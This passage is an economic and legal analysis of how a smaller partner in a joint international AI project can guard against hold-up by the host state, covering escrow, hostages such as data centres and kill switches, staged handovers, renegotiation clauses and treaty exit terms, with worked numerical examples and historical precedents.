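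An older model is the easiest of these to agree on, because releasing it adds less danger than releasing the newest one. Sealed chips in a neutral country could follow the Tehran terms on ownership and observers, but an independent judge would decide whether to return them, instead of B having the right to demand them back. The chips should sit in a finished data centre that B can use remotely. Otherwise B would have to ship them home and might wait up to a year for a building to house them.

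Escrow doesn't work for staff, because no agent can hold a research team for five years and then release it still able to do its work. B can deposit the team's written records, but it still has to keep its core staff employed.

Money is particularly useful if the host provides it. Suppose A deposits 22.5, which the holder will pay to B if A ends B's access. A's fallback drops from 70 to 47.5, while B's rises from 5 to 27.5. The gain from staying together is still 25, so after renegotiation B gets 27.5 + 12.5 = 40, as promised. Each unit deposited adds a full unit to B's share because it both lowers A's fallback and raises B's.

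Few governments would lock up almost a quarter of the project's value, and the escrow holder's government might freeze the money. In October 2026 Iran demanded, among other things, the release of its assets abroad. The deposit can also be too large. With 30 in escrow, B would get 47.5 after renegotiation, so if B could collect the money by walking out, it would have a reason to reopen the terms itself. The judge must therefore be able to tell a suspension by A from a withdrawal by B.

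## Exchange hostages and spread the data centres

A hostage is something of value that a party loses if it breaks or reopens the agreement, such as money it has placed in escrow. Party A could also put data centres on its partners' territory or let them switch the joint project off. These hostages leave A with less to fall back on if the agreement fails, which helps party B even if B no longer has its own programme.

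### Why a party would give a hostage

Williamson set out the economic argument in a 1983 article and reworked it in his book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In his model, a supplier has to buy specialised equipment before the buyer knows how much it will want the goods.

Suppose the equipment costs 10 and the goods then cost 30 to make. The goods may be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel without penalty, the supplier has to charge 50. The buyer then takes the goods half the time, and the margin of 20 on those sales covers the equipment on average. If the buyer instead forfeits 10 when it cancels, the supplier can charge 40, because it gets 10 above its running costs whether or not the buyer cancels. The buyer's average profit rises from 12.5 to 14.5, so it has reason to give this hostage voluntarily.

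In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) works out that a hostage is large enough if it is worth more to the giver than the giver would gain by breaking its word. A gains 22.5 by reopening the terms, so a hostage worth 23 to A would stop it if A lost the hostage as soon as it reopened them. But somebody would have to decide whether A's demand was a hold-up or a reasonable request. That is much harder than telling whether the project has broken up, so A would probably lose the hostage only if the project broke up.

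In that case the hostage works by lowering A's fallback, *a*. If A stands to lose 20 when the project ends, *a* falls from 70 to 50, and staying together is worth 100 − 50 − 5 = 45 more than separating. B then gets 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 after renegotiation, instead of 17.5. That is more than the 20 it had alone, so B is better off joining even if hold-up is certain. A hostage of just over 5 would be enough to make B better off joining, but restoring B's full 40 would take a hostage of 45. Under the other bargaining rule, where an outside option counts only if a party would take it, a hostage of 20 raises B's share from 30 to 50.

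B still gets only 5 if the talks collapse, so it can't ignore the risk of hold-up completely. If half of all hold-up attempts end in collapse, the hostage of 20 raises the highest probability of hold-up that B can accept from 0.70 to 0.84.

### What makes a good hostage

Williamson suggests that a king who loves his two daughters equally and must give one up as a hostage should send the ugly one, because her captors have less reason to keep her. Parisi (2017) defines a hostage as something valuable to the giver but worth little or nothing to the holder, whereas both sides value collateral about equally.

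Williamson recommends the ugly princess if the holder only wants to find out whether the giver is reliable, but says a holder that also needs compensation for its losses will want something it can use. B needs compensation because it would have to rebuild. If A's data centre on B's soil were worth 20 to either of them, *a* would fall to 50 and *b* would rise to 25, so B would get 37.5.

However, B might then seize the data centre without good cause. According to Williamson, the holder of a hostage can provoke a breach, rely on a technicality, or exaggerate its own investment. He thinks the danger is greatest when the holder could use the assets to enter the giver's business, as B could if it still had a research team. A would be safer if the chips couldn't run without its permission. A would still lose the data centre in a dispute, but B couldn't do much with it.

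Each side can instead put an asset of its own at risk without handing it over. Williamson's example is oil companies that supply each other in different regions, with each building extra capacity to serve the other. If they fall out, each still owns its plant but has lost the customer for the extra capacity, and neither holds anything of the other's that it could refuse to return. A chip supplier and a host could do something similar if the supplier expanded a factory for the joint project and the host designed its data centres around that supplier's chips.

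The holder also has to judge what the hostage is worth to the giver, and be willing to carry out the penalty. In 1152 King Stephen of England, besieging a castle at Newbury, took the commander's young son as a hostage for a truce. The father broke the truce and reportedly said that he could make better sons. Stephen had overestimated what the boy was worth to his father, as Friedman points out in *The Hostage Problem*. Stephen also couldn't bring himself to kill the child. B could likewise overvalue an ageing data centre by going by what A paid for it, or be unwilling to switch off a project that its own hospitals depend on.

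### Hostages for an AI project

| Hostage | What A loses if the project ends | Can the holder use it? | How A could reduce its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's data centre on B's soil | The computing it provides | Yes, unless the chips need A's permission | Let it age and build new ones at home |
| B's future deliveries of chips or chipmaking equipment | Growth in its computing, but not the chips it already has | Yes, by selling to someone else | Stockpile, or develop other suppliers |
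| Money on deposit | A fixed sum | Yes | Wait until the sum no longer matters |
| A switch that stops the joint data centres | The computing they provide | No | Copy the weights, or disable the switch |

The last column matters most over a long agreement, because A can do most of these things gradually and without breaking any rule. B should therefore revalue each hostage every year, based on how much A would lose without it at that point.

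### Half the computing abroad and a switch for every founder

MacAskill's Forethought proposal combines two of these hostages. It would put half of the project's computing in the United States and spread the other half among the other founders. It would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI.

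Losing half the computing may only delay the host. If its computing doubles every six months, as Gan's model of a pause assumes, it would be back to the old total in six months. The location matters more because the eight smaller founders would have the other half. Together, they could also unlock the weights under the plan's split key, so they could carry on without the United States. Suppose this lowered *a* to 50 and raised *b* to 15. B would then get 15 + 17.5 = 32.5.

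That calculation treats the eight as one party. If they divided their half equally, each would host about 6% of the computing, a weak fallback for a country that quarrels with the United States on its own. The draft treaty doesn't guarantee even that share, because it puts the second half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". A single ally could therefore host all of it, and the literal wording doesn't exclude the United States.

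The switches appear in the plan but not in the draft treaty, and Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could use them alone, whether they would stop every data centre or only some, or how long the stoppage would last. If any founder could stop everything indefinitely, New Zealand could hold up the other eight. If six founders had to agree, B would seldom find enough allies. One compromise would let a single founder stop the project for a few days and require three or four to extend the stoppage. B could then harm A immediately but would need other founders' support to do lasting damage.

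### What a switch is worth once A has the weights

A switch on a data centre stops the chips inside it. If A has copied the weights, it can run the model on chips that the switch doesn't control, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

If A had a copy and some chips of its own, its fallback might be 55. B would then get 25, instead of the 32.5 it would get if the switch held A's fallback at 40. If A could also bypass the switch in its own buildings, B would go back to getting 17.5.

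A copied model goes out of date, so the switch keeps more of its value while progress is fast and each new model needs a huge training run. The switch loses the most value if the copied model can develop its successors with little compute. This is close to the situation MacAskill has in mind, in which the host takes over after the project has created AGI. The switch would then add little unless encryption had kept the host from copying the model.

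The design of the switch also matters. A host could block a stop signal by cutting a cable, but chips that need fresh permission from the partners every few days would shut down if the cable stayed cut. Requiring permission protects B better, but an accidental cable break could also cause a shutdown.

### Urenco

Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations, has spread its plants among its member countries for decades. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the partnership by signing the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The text, in the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), entitles each country to an equal interest in the joint enterprises. A Joint Committee, on which each government has one vote, supervises the enterprises and must make every decision unanimously.

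The committee approves the sites of major plants and decides whether technology or equipment may leave the three countries. According to Urenco's *Governance*, it has no part in day-to-day operations, so a committee veto can't easily interrupt a partner's supply. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares, and two German utilities own the rest.

Carnegie Endowment (2013) lists one European Urenco plant in each partner country: Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it a claim on a plant in France, but each Urenco partner has a plant that it could physically keep if the others turned against it. A partner that seized the plant on its territory would lose its interest in the other two.

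Another clause in the treaty would be useful to party B. The joint enterprises must do their best to meet every order from customers in a member country, even if they have to build new capacity. If the enterprises and the other governments won't pay the full cost of that capacity, the customer's side can pay the rest, and the enterprises must then meet the order. This prevents partners from keeping a member short of fuel by refusing to invest.

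In return, the three countries gave up the right to exploit the centrifuge process commercially on their own. But a country that wants to start a new commercial research programme can go ahead by itself if it first offers the programme to the joint enterprise and the enterprise doesn't accept within four months. The country must also offer the results in the same way before using them. A similar rule would let B restart a line of work that the host had neglected.

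Urenco's divided plants and equal votes have lasted for more than fifty years, but under fairly easy conditions. The three countries were allies of roughly similar standing in this technology, and they could buy enriched uranium elsewhere. None of them was in A's position, with a fallback of 70 against a partner's 5.

### The International Space Station

Mutual dependence came under much greater strain on the Space Station. NASA's *The International Space Station*, updated in July 2024, describes how the station's Russian and American halves rely on each other. Russian engines raise the station's orbit and move it out of the way of debris. American gyroscopes keep it correctly oriented from day to day, and American solar panels supply extra power to the Russian half. The station wasn't designed to be taken apart, and astronauts and cosmonauts aren't trained to run each other's modules without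 help.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the United States imposed sanctions, the head of the Russian space agency raised the possibility of pulling out and letting the station fall. Russia did neither, and later that year the two sides agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment. Russia committed to the station until 2028 and then, in July 2026, until 2030, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

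This is good evidence that mutual dependence can survive a very serious quarrel. Neither country could have kept a working station by seizing its half, so leaving would have harmed its own programme. But neither country had much to gain by leaving, whereas a host that was about to get far ahead in AI would be much more tempted to leave.

NASA also began to look for substitutes. New Space Economy's *How ISS Reboosts Raise Orbit and Affect Station Structure* (2026) describes how an American cargo ship, Cygnus, raised the station's orbit on 25 June 2022 with a burn of about five minutes. Two years later NASA still called this capability limited, because the Russian half had to keep the station steady during the burn. Fully replacing Russian propulsion would have taken considerable time and money. The host of an AI project could probably replace a partner's software much faster, so B should look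 for dependence on things that are slow to build, such as chipmaking equipment.

On the International Space Station, each side is also affected by the other's faults. A tunnel in the Russian half has leaked air for years, and in June 2026 five of the seven people on board had to shelter in an American capsule. NASA and Roscosmos disagree about how serious the leaks are. Partners who build an AI project that none of them can run alone will likewise all be affected by its worst-maintained part.

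### How hostages fail

A country can seize a data centre on its territory for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A new government might nationalise foreign property, or an ally might claim the chips in an emergency. Spreading A's hostages over several countries limits what any one country can take, but it also gives more governments the opportunity to seize some of them.

An outsider can destroy the hostage too. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war that began in February 2026. It calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Serving customers on different sides of world politics didn't protect the buildings. If such a strike destroyed A's hostage, B would lose its protection even though A had kept every promise. The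 agreement should therefore oblige A to replace a destroyed hostage by a fixed date, and perhaps to put up money in the meantime.

Some hostages lose their value as AI advances. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the power shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that sums which look very large today might seem trivial after massive economic growth. In the running example, a hostage of 20 restores 10 of the 22.5 that B loses to hold-up. If everything except the hostage grew tenfold, B would lose 225 and the hostage would still restore only 10. A fixed share of the project's newest chips would keep pace with growth much better than a fixed sum.

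A host's willingness to give a hostage at signing is encouraging, because a host that planned to reopen the terms would probably resist giving one. But Patell and Guest note that the people in charge change, so that willingness is weak evidence about the government in office ten years later.

A host might also keep its hostage by degrading the service without formally ending it. Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows its service, quietly makes a model less accurate or substitutes an older one, and can plausibly deny having done so. B needs the agreement to measure speed and quality, and to count it as a breach if either stays too low for too long.

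Shutdown switches can be triggered by accident. If each of nine founders had a 2% chance a year of triggering a shutdown by mistake, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown would be about 17% a year. If two founders had to act together and their mistakes were independent, it would be about 1.3%. But a single faulty software update could affect all of them, so the real chance would be higher. Hospitals or power grids that rely on the joint model would need a backup that the switch doesn't control.

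### Threatened sabotage

B might think it doesn't need A's consent if it can threaten to damage A's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers will deter one another in roughly this way. A state that saw a rival about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

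Williamson distinguishes commitments, which partners make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over the other. A host that gives a hostage deliberately leaves it exposed in return for better terms, but a host that fears sabotage has strong reason to hide its data centres, defend them and prepare to retaliate.

Retaliation makes the threat worth less to B. Suppose B could do damage of 20 to A, but A's response would cost B 15. If the project broke up this way, A would have 50 and B would have −10. B would get (100 − 10 − 50)/2 = 20 after renegotiation, compared with 27.5 if A had given a hostage of the same size. B would get even the 20 only if A believed the threat, and A might not, since carrying it out would leave B worse off.

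B's threat to attack a data centre is more believable when its survival is at stake. A country might well attack to prevent a rival from dominating it permanently, but it is very unlikely to do so because an ally cut its share of computing by a third. For a smaller dispute like that, the parties can choose a hostage whose value matches what is at stake.

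## Stage the handover and set rules for renegotiation

Hostages and escrow reduce what party A could gain once party B has given up its capability. The timing of the deal can also protect B, if A pays before B becomes exposed or B gives up its capability gradually. The parties can agree at signing how any later renegotiation will work.

### Payment before the handover

An advance payment of just over 2.5 would persuade B to join even if B were sure that A would reopen the terms, but B would need an advance of 22.5 to receive the full 40 it was due. A can afford that, because it would still have 82.5 − 22.5 = 60, the full amount it was due.

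But A won't pay B 22.5 on top of a promised share of 40. If it paid both, it would end up with 37.5, less than the 40 it could get alone. A should instead pay B 22.5 at the start and promise it only 17.5 later. A then has no reason to reopen the terms, because bargaining would also give B 17.5. If *a* turns out to be 90 instead of 70, however, bargaining would leave B with 7.5, so A could still take 10 from B by renegotiating.

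B might also keep the money and not hand anything over. An escrow holder could prevent this by paying B only when inspectors confirm the handover. That works for closing a data centre or delivering chips, but not for effort. Suppose B's engineers could add 10 to the project's value through work that costs B 6. B would keep at most 5 after bargaining, so it would probably assign weaker people instead. A larger advance payment wouldn't change this, because B keeps the payment either way.

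### Handing over a quarter at a time

Suppose B hands over its capability in four equal parts, and each part has a proportional effect on the two fallbacks.

| Handed over so far | A's fallback (a) | B's fallback (b) | B's share if A reopens the terms now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| A quarter | 47.5 | 16.25 | 34.4 |
| Half | 55 | 12.5 | 28.8 |
| Three quarters | 62.5 | 8.75 | 23.1 |
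| Everything | 70 | 5 | 17.5 |

These figures assume that the project is still worth 100 and that A keeps to the new terms. If so, only the last quarter takes B below the 20 it had alone.

Staging doesn't help much by itself, though, because A can wait. A would gain 5.6 by reopening the terms after the first quarter, but 22.5 by reopening them after the last. B needs A to give something up at each stage, so that B can stop the handover if A doesn't. For example, A could pay the 22.5 in four parts, one for each quarter. If A failed to pay for the first quarter, B would have lost 5.6 and would still have most of its capability. Ukraine's exchange of warheads for reactor fuel had a similar advantage.

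B can also choose what to give up first. Sharing its methods and a copy of its models strengthens A but leaves B's fallback largely intact, while closing a laboratory mainly weakens B. In the extreme case of each, using the earlier figures, B would get 25 if A reopened the terms after the sharing and the two reached a new deal, and 32.5 if this happened after the closure. If the talks collapsed, B would have 20 after sharing but only 5 after closing. Sharing first is therefore better for B if more than a third of hold-up attempts would end the project.

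### Why the last stage can undo the others

If A pays after each delivery, its only reason to pay is that B could otherwise stop delivering. Once B has delivered the last quarter, it has nothing left to withhold, so A has no reason to pay. B foresees this and won't deliver the last quarter. The third quarter then becomes the final one, so A has no reason to pay for it either, and B won't deliver it. The same reasoning applies to the second quarter and then the first.

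Hart describes a similar problem with a loan to the manager of a mine. She owes $80 but has only $40. The mine will earn another $100 if she keeps running it, and the lender could sell it now for $60. Both would do better if she kept running it and paid the lender out of the $100. But the mine will be worthless once it has earned that money, so the lender will have no way to make her pay. Because it can't trust her promise, the lender sells the mine now.

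Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, avoid this problem by leaving the number of stages open. In their model, a seller invests in something that the buyer can use without paying, and no court can enforce payment. If the seller had to invest everything at once, the buyer would pay nothing, so the seller would invest nothing. Instead, the seller invests in instalments, and the buyer repays each one to get the next. Outside events may end the relationship after any instalment, but neither side knows in advance which will be the last.

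Each instalment has to be small compared with the benefits still to come, or the buyer would do better to keep it and not pay. The instalments therefore shrink as less remains to be done. In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, the ideal investment is 1, which would produce a net benefit of 1, and the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each instalment. The seller first invests 0.20, and their formula gives 0.11 and 0.08 for the next two instalments. The first instalment produces 70% of the possible benefit, and the first five produce 91%. Total investment never passes 0.81, though it would get closer to 1 if the relationship were less likely to end.

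This suggests a large first step for B, followed by smaller ones, with no announced final step. B would always keep some capability, which is acceptable if the project is meant to share the benefits of AI but a serious obstacle if the agreement is meant to disarm B completely.

Pitchford and Snyder also point out that some investments are hard to divide and that a fixed cost of checking each instalment would make the arrangement unravel. Inspecting a data centre might cost about the same whether B has delivered ten thousand chips or ten, so at some point the next delivery isn't worth the cost of inspecting it. A research team is also hard to divide, since half a team may be worth much less than half as much as the whole team.

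They contrast their model with staged finance for new companies, in which each investment adds to the collateral the investor could seize. The investor's position improves over time, so the instalments can eventually grow. B could copy this by getting something durable at each stage, such as a recent copy of the weights or control of another data centre. If B received only money and spent it, its position would steadily worsen.

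### Can a clever contract remove hold-up?

Economists have also looked for contracts that would protect B even after a complete handover. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked whether the parties could fill the gaps in a contract by including a procedure for revising its terms. They found that such a procedure is severely limited, because the parties can always cancel the contract and negotiate a new one.

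*Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) showed that the problem disappears in the same model if a court can verify whether the seller delivered. The contract gives the seller the right to decide whether to deliver, and sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. The buyer therefore can't get a lower price by threatening to refuse the goods. B could have a similar right to supply engineers and computing each year in return for a fixed amount of access, though that right would be useless once B had nothing left to supply.

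*Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* defends a version of the buyer-option contract in which the buyer chooses the product and decides whether to accept it. Its result depends on how one models a buyer who proposes something wasteful just to improve its bargaining position.

Hart also discusses a simpler contract, which would give one party the right to make the final offer and penalise the other for making counteroffers. After the handover, staying together is worth 25 more than separating. If B had the right, it could offer A slightly more than 70 and keep nearly 30, whereas B would get little more than 5 if A had it. But the party without the right gains nothing from its own improvements to the project, and Hart knows of few contracts that assign bargaining power in this way.

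*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) makes the most ambitious claim, that the parties don't need to describe future events if they can estimate how much those events might be worth to them. They can agree on the payoffs now and fill in the physical details later, with challenges and fines to deter lying, as in the coal example. The court only has to check whether a proposed action is feasible and enforce the outcome, without knowing what anything is worth to either side. The parties would rarely need the full procedure, because one of them could first propose a settlement and the other would have to pay a small fee to refuse it.

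Renegotiation is a problem for this scheme too. Suppose B challenges A's figures and would owe an outsider 20 if the challenge failed. Both parties would rather cancel the fine and share the 20, so A might gain 10 by making an honest challenge fail. Maskin and Tirole propose that B instead pay the fine to A, with the amount set by a gamble that A values at nothing but that B, which dislikes risk, would pay a lot to avoid.

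Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied that renegotiation can restore the hold-up problem. According to Hart, their argument requires that neither party minds risk, that no third party can take part, and that the parties can always renegotiate after any procedure ends. He isn't comfortable with these assumptions.

Between states, the assumption about renegotiation is clearly realistic. The other two are not, since governments dislike risk and can appoint a neutral country. But it is hard to imagine a government paying an enormous fine because of the result of a lottery. Hart and Moore's conclusion therefore seems safer for B to plan on, even though Maskin and Tirole may have the stronger theoretical argument.

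Ordinary contracts may achieve a lot if a court enforces them. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) show that a fixed-price contract with standard remedies for breach can often give the parties efficient incentives to invest. Under these remedies, a court orders the party that breaks the contract either to compensate the other party for the gain it expected or to perform the contract. If A had to compensate B for ending the project, it would owe B's quasi-rent of 35. Leaving would then be worth 35 to A instead of 70, so A would keep to the original terms and get 60.

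### Replacing the court

| Device | What a court would have to do | What might replace it between states |
|---|---|---|
| Option contract | Verify delivery and collect the payment | Inspectors, and an escrow holder that pays when they confirm delivery |
| Right to make the final offer | Enforce the deadline and penalise counteroffers | A deposit that a party loses if it makes a forbidden offer |
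| Challenges and fines | Check what is feasible and collect large fines | A technical panel, with the fines already on deposit |
| Compensation for breach | Decide who broke the agreement and value the loss | Arbitrators, with the amount agreed and deposited at signing |

Governments could also make their promises in public, so that leaders who broke them would lose support. Patell and Guest doubt that this would restrain a country with a decisive lead in AI. They think American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit. Voters might care more about a promise to a close ally.

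None of these substitutes can stop the parties from renegotiating. If the agreement banned renegotiation, A could offer B 17.5 to delete the ban, and B would accept if its alternative was 5. B should therefore focus more on what it would get by refusing A's demand than on whether the agreement allows A to make it.

### Clauses for a later dispute

B would probably benefit most from a clause that keeps the old terms in force until the parties agree on new ones. A would then get 60 and B 40 during a deadlock, so A could threaten B only by leaving, which is worth 70 to A. A hostage worth 10 to A would cancel its gain from leaving. If A could suspend B's access during the talks, the hostage would have to be worth 45. The clause is therefore valuable only if something physically prevents a suspension, such as a split key or data centres on B's territory. A clause under which B's access expires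 unless the parties renew it would favour A.

A formula for dividing the benefits is better for B than a fixed amount if the project grows, and worse if it shrinks. If V doubled, a promise of 40 units would give B only a fifth of the total, and B would have to ask for more when its position was weakest. A promise of 40% would give it 80 units without any talks. The agreement must prevent A from changing what the formula measures, for example by reclassifying its newest data centre as a national facility. A promise to give B the same model, at the same speed, as the host's own agencies would be harder to evade.

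Limits on which terms the parties may renegotiate favour B if they protect its share, its access and its right to leave. A review favours B if it takes place just before B hands over the next part of its capability, because B can still refuse to do so, and favours A if it takes place after the handover.

Safety rules may have to change faster than any review allows. In MIRI's proposed agreement, a technical body could immediately adjust the limits on training and chip clusters if waiting would be a security risk. The change would last for 30 days unless the agreement's Council objected. In a joint project, a host with influence over such a body could repeatedly restrict B's access. Emergency changes should therefore expire unless B accepts them or an independent panel renews them.

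Arbitration favours B if the arbitrators must apply the original terms. If they can instead set whatever terms seem fair, A can argue that the project now depends much more on its data centres than on B's engineers. Arbitrators who split the difference would also reward extreme demands. If B asked for its original 40 and A offered 17.5, they would award B 28.75, but if A offered only 5, they would award 22.5. Requiring them to choose one of the two proposals unchanged would give A a reason to make a moderate offer. Delay also favours A, unless the original terms apply until the dispute is settled.

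A clause that automatically returns B's chips after a breach would also help B. Suppose getting the chips back would reduce A's fallback from 70 to 50 and raise B's from 5 to 11. B would then get 30.5 after renegotiation, instead of 17.5. Because chips become obsolete, the clause should entitle B to equivalent computing power instead of the original chips. But A would have to release the hardware, so the protection is weak if A can keep it in its building and dispute the breach.

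### Precise shares and flexible methods

In Hart and Moore's theory, a contract sets what each side feels entitled to, and a party that gets less retaliates by "shading", which means doing a poor job while staying within the terms. The two sides can't bargain shading away, because no contract can specify it.

Suppose B feels entitled to 40 and gets 17.5. If B responds by shading by half the shortfall, A loses 11.25, which is half its gain from reopening the terms. But B can do this only while A still needs B's people, because an engineer whose work A can easily replace can't do much damage by working slowly.

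Precise terms reduce such resentment but can prevent worthwhile trades. In Hart's example, a buyer wants an item worth 20, which will cost the seller either 10 or 16 to make. A contract that lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16 allows trade in both cases, but when the cost is 10, the buyer pays 10 and the seller resents not getting 16. A fixed price of 10 avoids the resentment but rules out trade when the cost is 16.

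If the seller shades by half of what it feels it has lost, and the chance of the higher cost is 20%, the fixed price is worth 8 to the buyer on average and the flexible price 6.4. If that chance is 60%, the flexible price is better, worth 5.2 compared with 4 for the fixed price. Laboratory experiments broadly fit the theory, but no one knows how much shading to assume for a government.

Precise terms can also make an agreement less adaptable. Organizations and Markets' *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013) summarises a paper in which Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that parties may leave gaps deliberately, because explicit clauses can make later renegotiation harder. In later work they add that an old contract can shape what seems fair in the next one. If circumstances have changed a lot, the parties may fail to agree even though both would gain.

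B might welcome some of that difficulty, since A would find it harder to demand a larger share. But it could be disastrous for technical rules, which will need frequent changes. Hart and Moore's model of employment suggests a compromise, in which the contract fixes the pay and lets one party choose the task, so they have less to argue about. In an AI agreement, the partners could fix B's percentage of the computing and guarantee it the same model as the host's agencies, but let the project's engineers choose the chips and training methods.

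## Write the exit terms

Party B's share in any renegotiation depends on what each party would have if the project ended. The exit clause lets the parties settle part of that in advance. It should state whether a party may leave, how much notice it must give, and what it may take. Existing treaties offer many examples of terms for leaving and notice, but fewer for dividing the assets, the term that matters most to B.

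### The right to leave

If a treaty has no exit clause, the default rules come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. Under Article 54, a party can leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty that doesn't mention leaving can leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. The Convention covers only treaties between states, so a company would have to rely on its contract.

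MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has no withdrawal clause, so Article 56 would apply. B could argue that the draft is only an interim arrangement and that the founders can't have meant to trap anyone in it. The host could reply that members join to stop separate frontier training, and that free exit would defeat this purpose. The treaty should state the exit terms so that B doesn't have to win this argument during a dispute.

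The Convention's other grounds for leaving would rarely help against hold-up. Article 62 allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks Article 62 might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A breakthrough inside the project probably wouldn't give either A or B grounds to leave, since the parties set up the project to achieve one.

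Article 60 deals with material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty with many members, the victim can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, but can end it only if all the other members agree. A host that stays within the letter of the agreement commits no breach. B therefore needs a right to leave that doesn't depend on proving a breach, perhaps triggered by the same 30 days of reduced access that trigger an escrow release.

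The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses a broader test. A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events, but it judges for itself whether they justify leaving. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union, so that it could build missile defences. Such a clause would let B leave without anyone's permission, but it would also let A leave after a breakthrough, when A would gain most from leaving.

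### How much notice?

Notice periods vary widely. A member can leave the World Bank's main lending arm on the day its notice arrives, under the *IBRD Articles of Agreement*. The Republic of China left Intelsat in 1976 on three months' notice, according to the United Nations' publication of Intelsat's founding treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971).

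| Agreement | Notice | Reason the leaver must give |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | None | None |
| Intelsat | Three months | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Extraordinary events |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | Four months | Extraordinary events |
| START (nuclear arms reduction, 1991) | Six months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | One year, after an initial three years | None |
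| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, after an initial period of about 14 years | None |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on the risk of an outside rival. A country that never signed, and was far behind, could obtain enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and start building a data centre. Members must be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, so the notice period matches the fastest data centre construction time so far. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so most required longer notice.

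That reasoning doesn't cover a dispute between members. A host with a working programme could be ready to leave in four months, while a party that had given up its own might not have finished a building by then.

B's rights during the notice period matter as much as the period's length. In the running example, the original terms give A 6 a year and B 4 a year when spread evenly over ten years. Suppose a party that leaves must give a year's notice, B keeps its full access during that year, and B can start rebuilding at once. B's fallback rises from 5 to 9, and A's falls from 70 to 69 because A has to share for another year. After renegotiation, B then gets 20, as much as it had alone, instead of 17.5.

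Now suppose A cuts off B's access on the first day, but B must stay disarmed until the year is over. B starts rebuilding after three years of compliance instead of two, so the rebuild takes six years instead of five. Counting the year of waiting, B has neither access nor its own capability for seven years. Its fallback drops to zero, and it gets only 15 after renegotiation.

A reasonable compromise would keep B's access in place during the notice period and let it hire people and build a data centre, but not train models. Construction takes 12 months in the example, so a year's notice would not delay B, and the other members would have a year to watch what it was building.

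The agreement should also specify what happens if a party gives notice and then changes its mind. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended its notice a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. If the full notice period had to start again after a suspension, a host couldn't keep a nearly expired notice in reserve as a threat.

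Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from one country ended the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits on warships lapsed two years later. The same rule would suit a party, B, that had stopped its own AI development. If another party, A, left the agreement, B's duty not to rebuild would end at the same time. Under an ordinary withdrawal clause, B might remain bound to the other members while A built up a lead in AI.

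### What leavers have received

Leaving a treaty doesn't undo what the parties did under it. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a party that leaves from future duties but preserves any rights and legal situations the treaty has already created. Article 69 lets a party ask for the earlier position to be restored as far as possible only if the treaty was void. If B had transferred ownership of its chips to the project, the default rules would therefore give it no claim to them.

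Under the World Bank's exit terms, the Bank buys back a departing member's shares at their book value on the day the member leaves. It pays nothing for at least six months, and withholds the money for as long as the government, its central bank or any of its agencies owes the Bank anything on a loan or guarantee. The former member also stays liable for its part of losses on loans made before it left.

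Book value is a reasonable measure for a bank, which mostly owns loans, but it would suit an AI project much less well. If B contributed chips that cost 10, and the project wrote them off evenly over five years, they would be worth 6 in its books after two years. The trained model might appear at almost nothing, because accountants usually treat research as a running cost. The host would probably keep the books, too, so B should ask for an outside valuer. It should also ask for enough money to replace what it gave up.

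Intelsat owned its satellites, and each member had a financial interest in the organisation. To value a departing member's interest, accountants took the original cost of all Intelsat's assets, subtracted depreciation and debts, and multiplied the result by the member's investment share. Intelsat repaid the departing member over the same period as it repaid the other members' capital, unless its board chose to pay sooner. The departing member still owed its share of contracts that Intelsat had authorised before the withdrawal notice, though the board could waive this. The member also kept any continuing rights it had acquired through membership and had not yet been compensated for.

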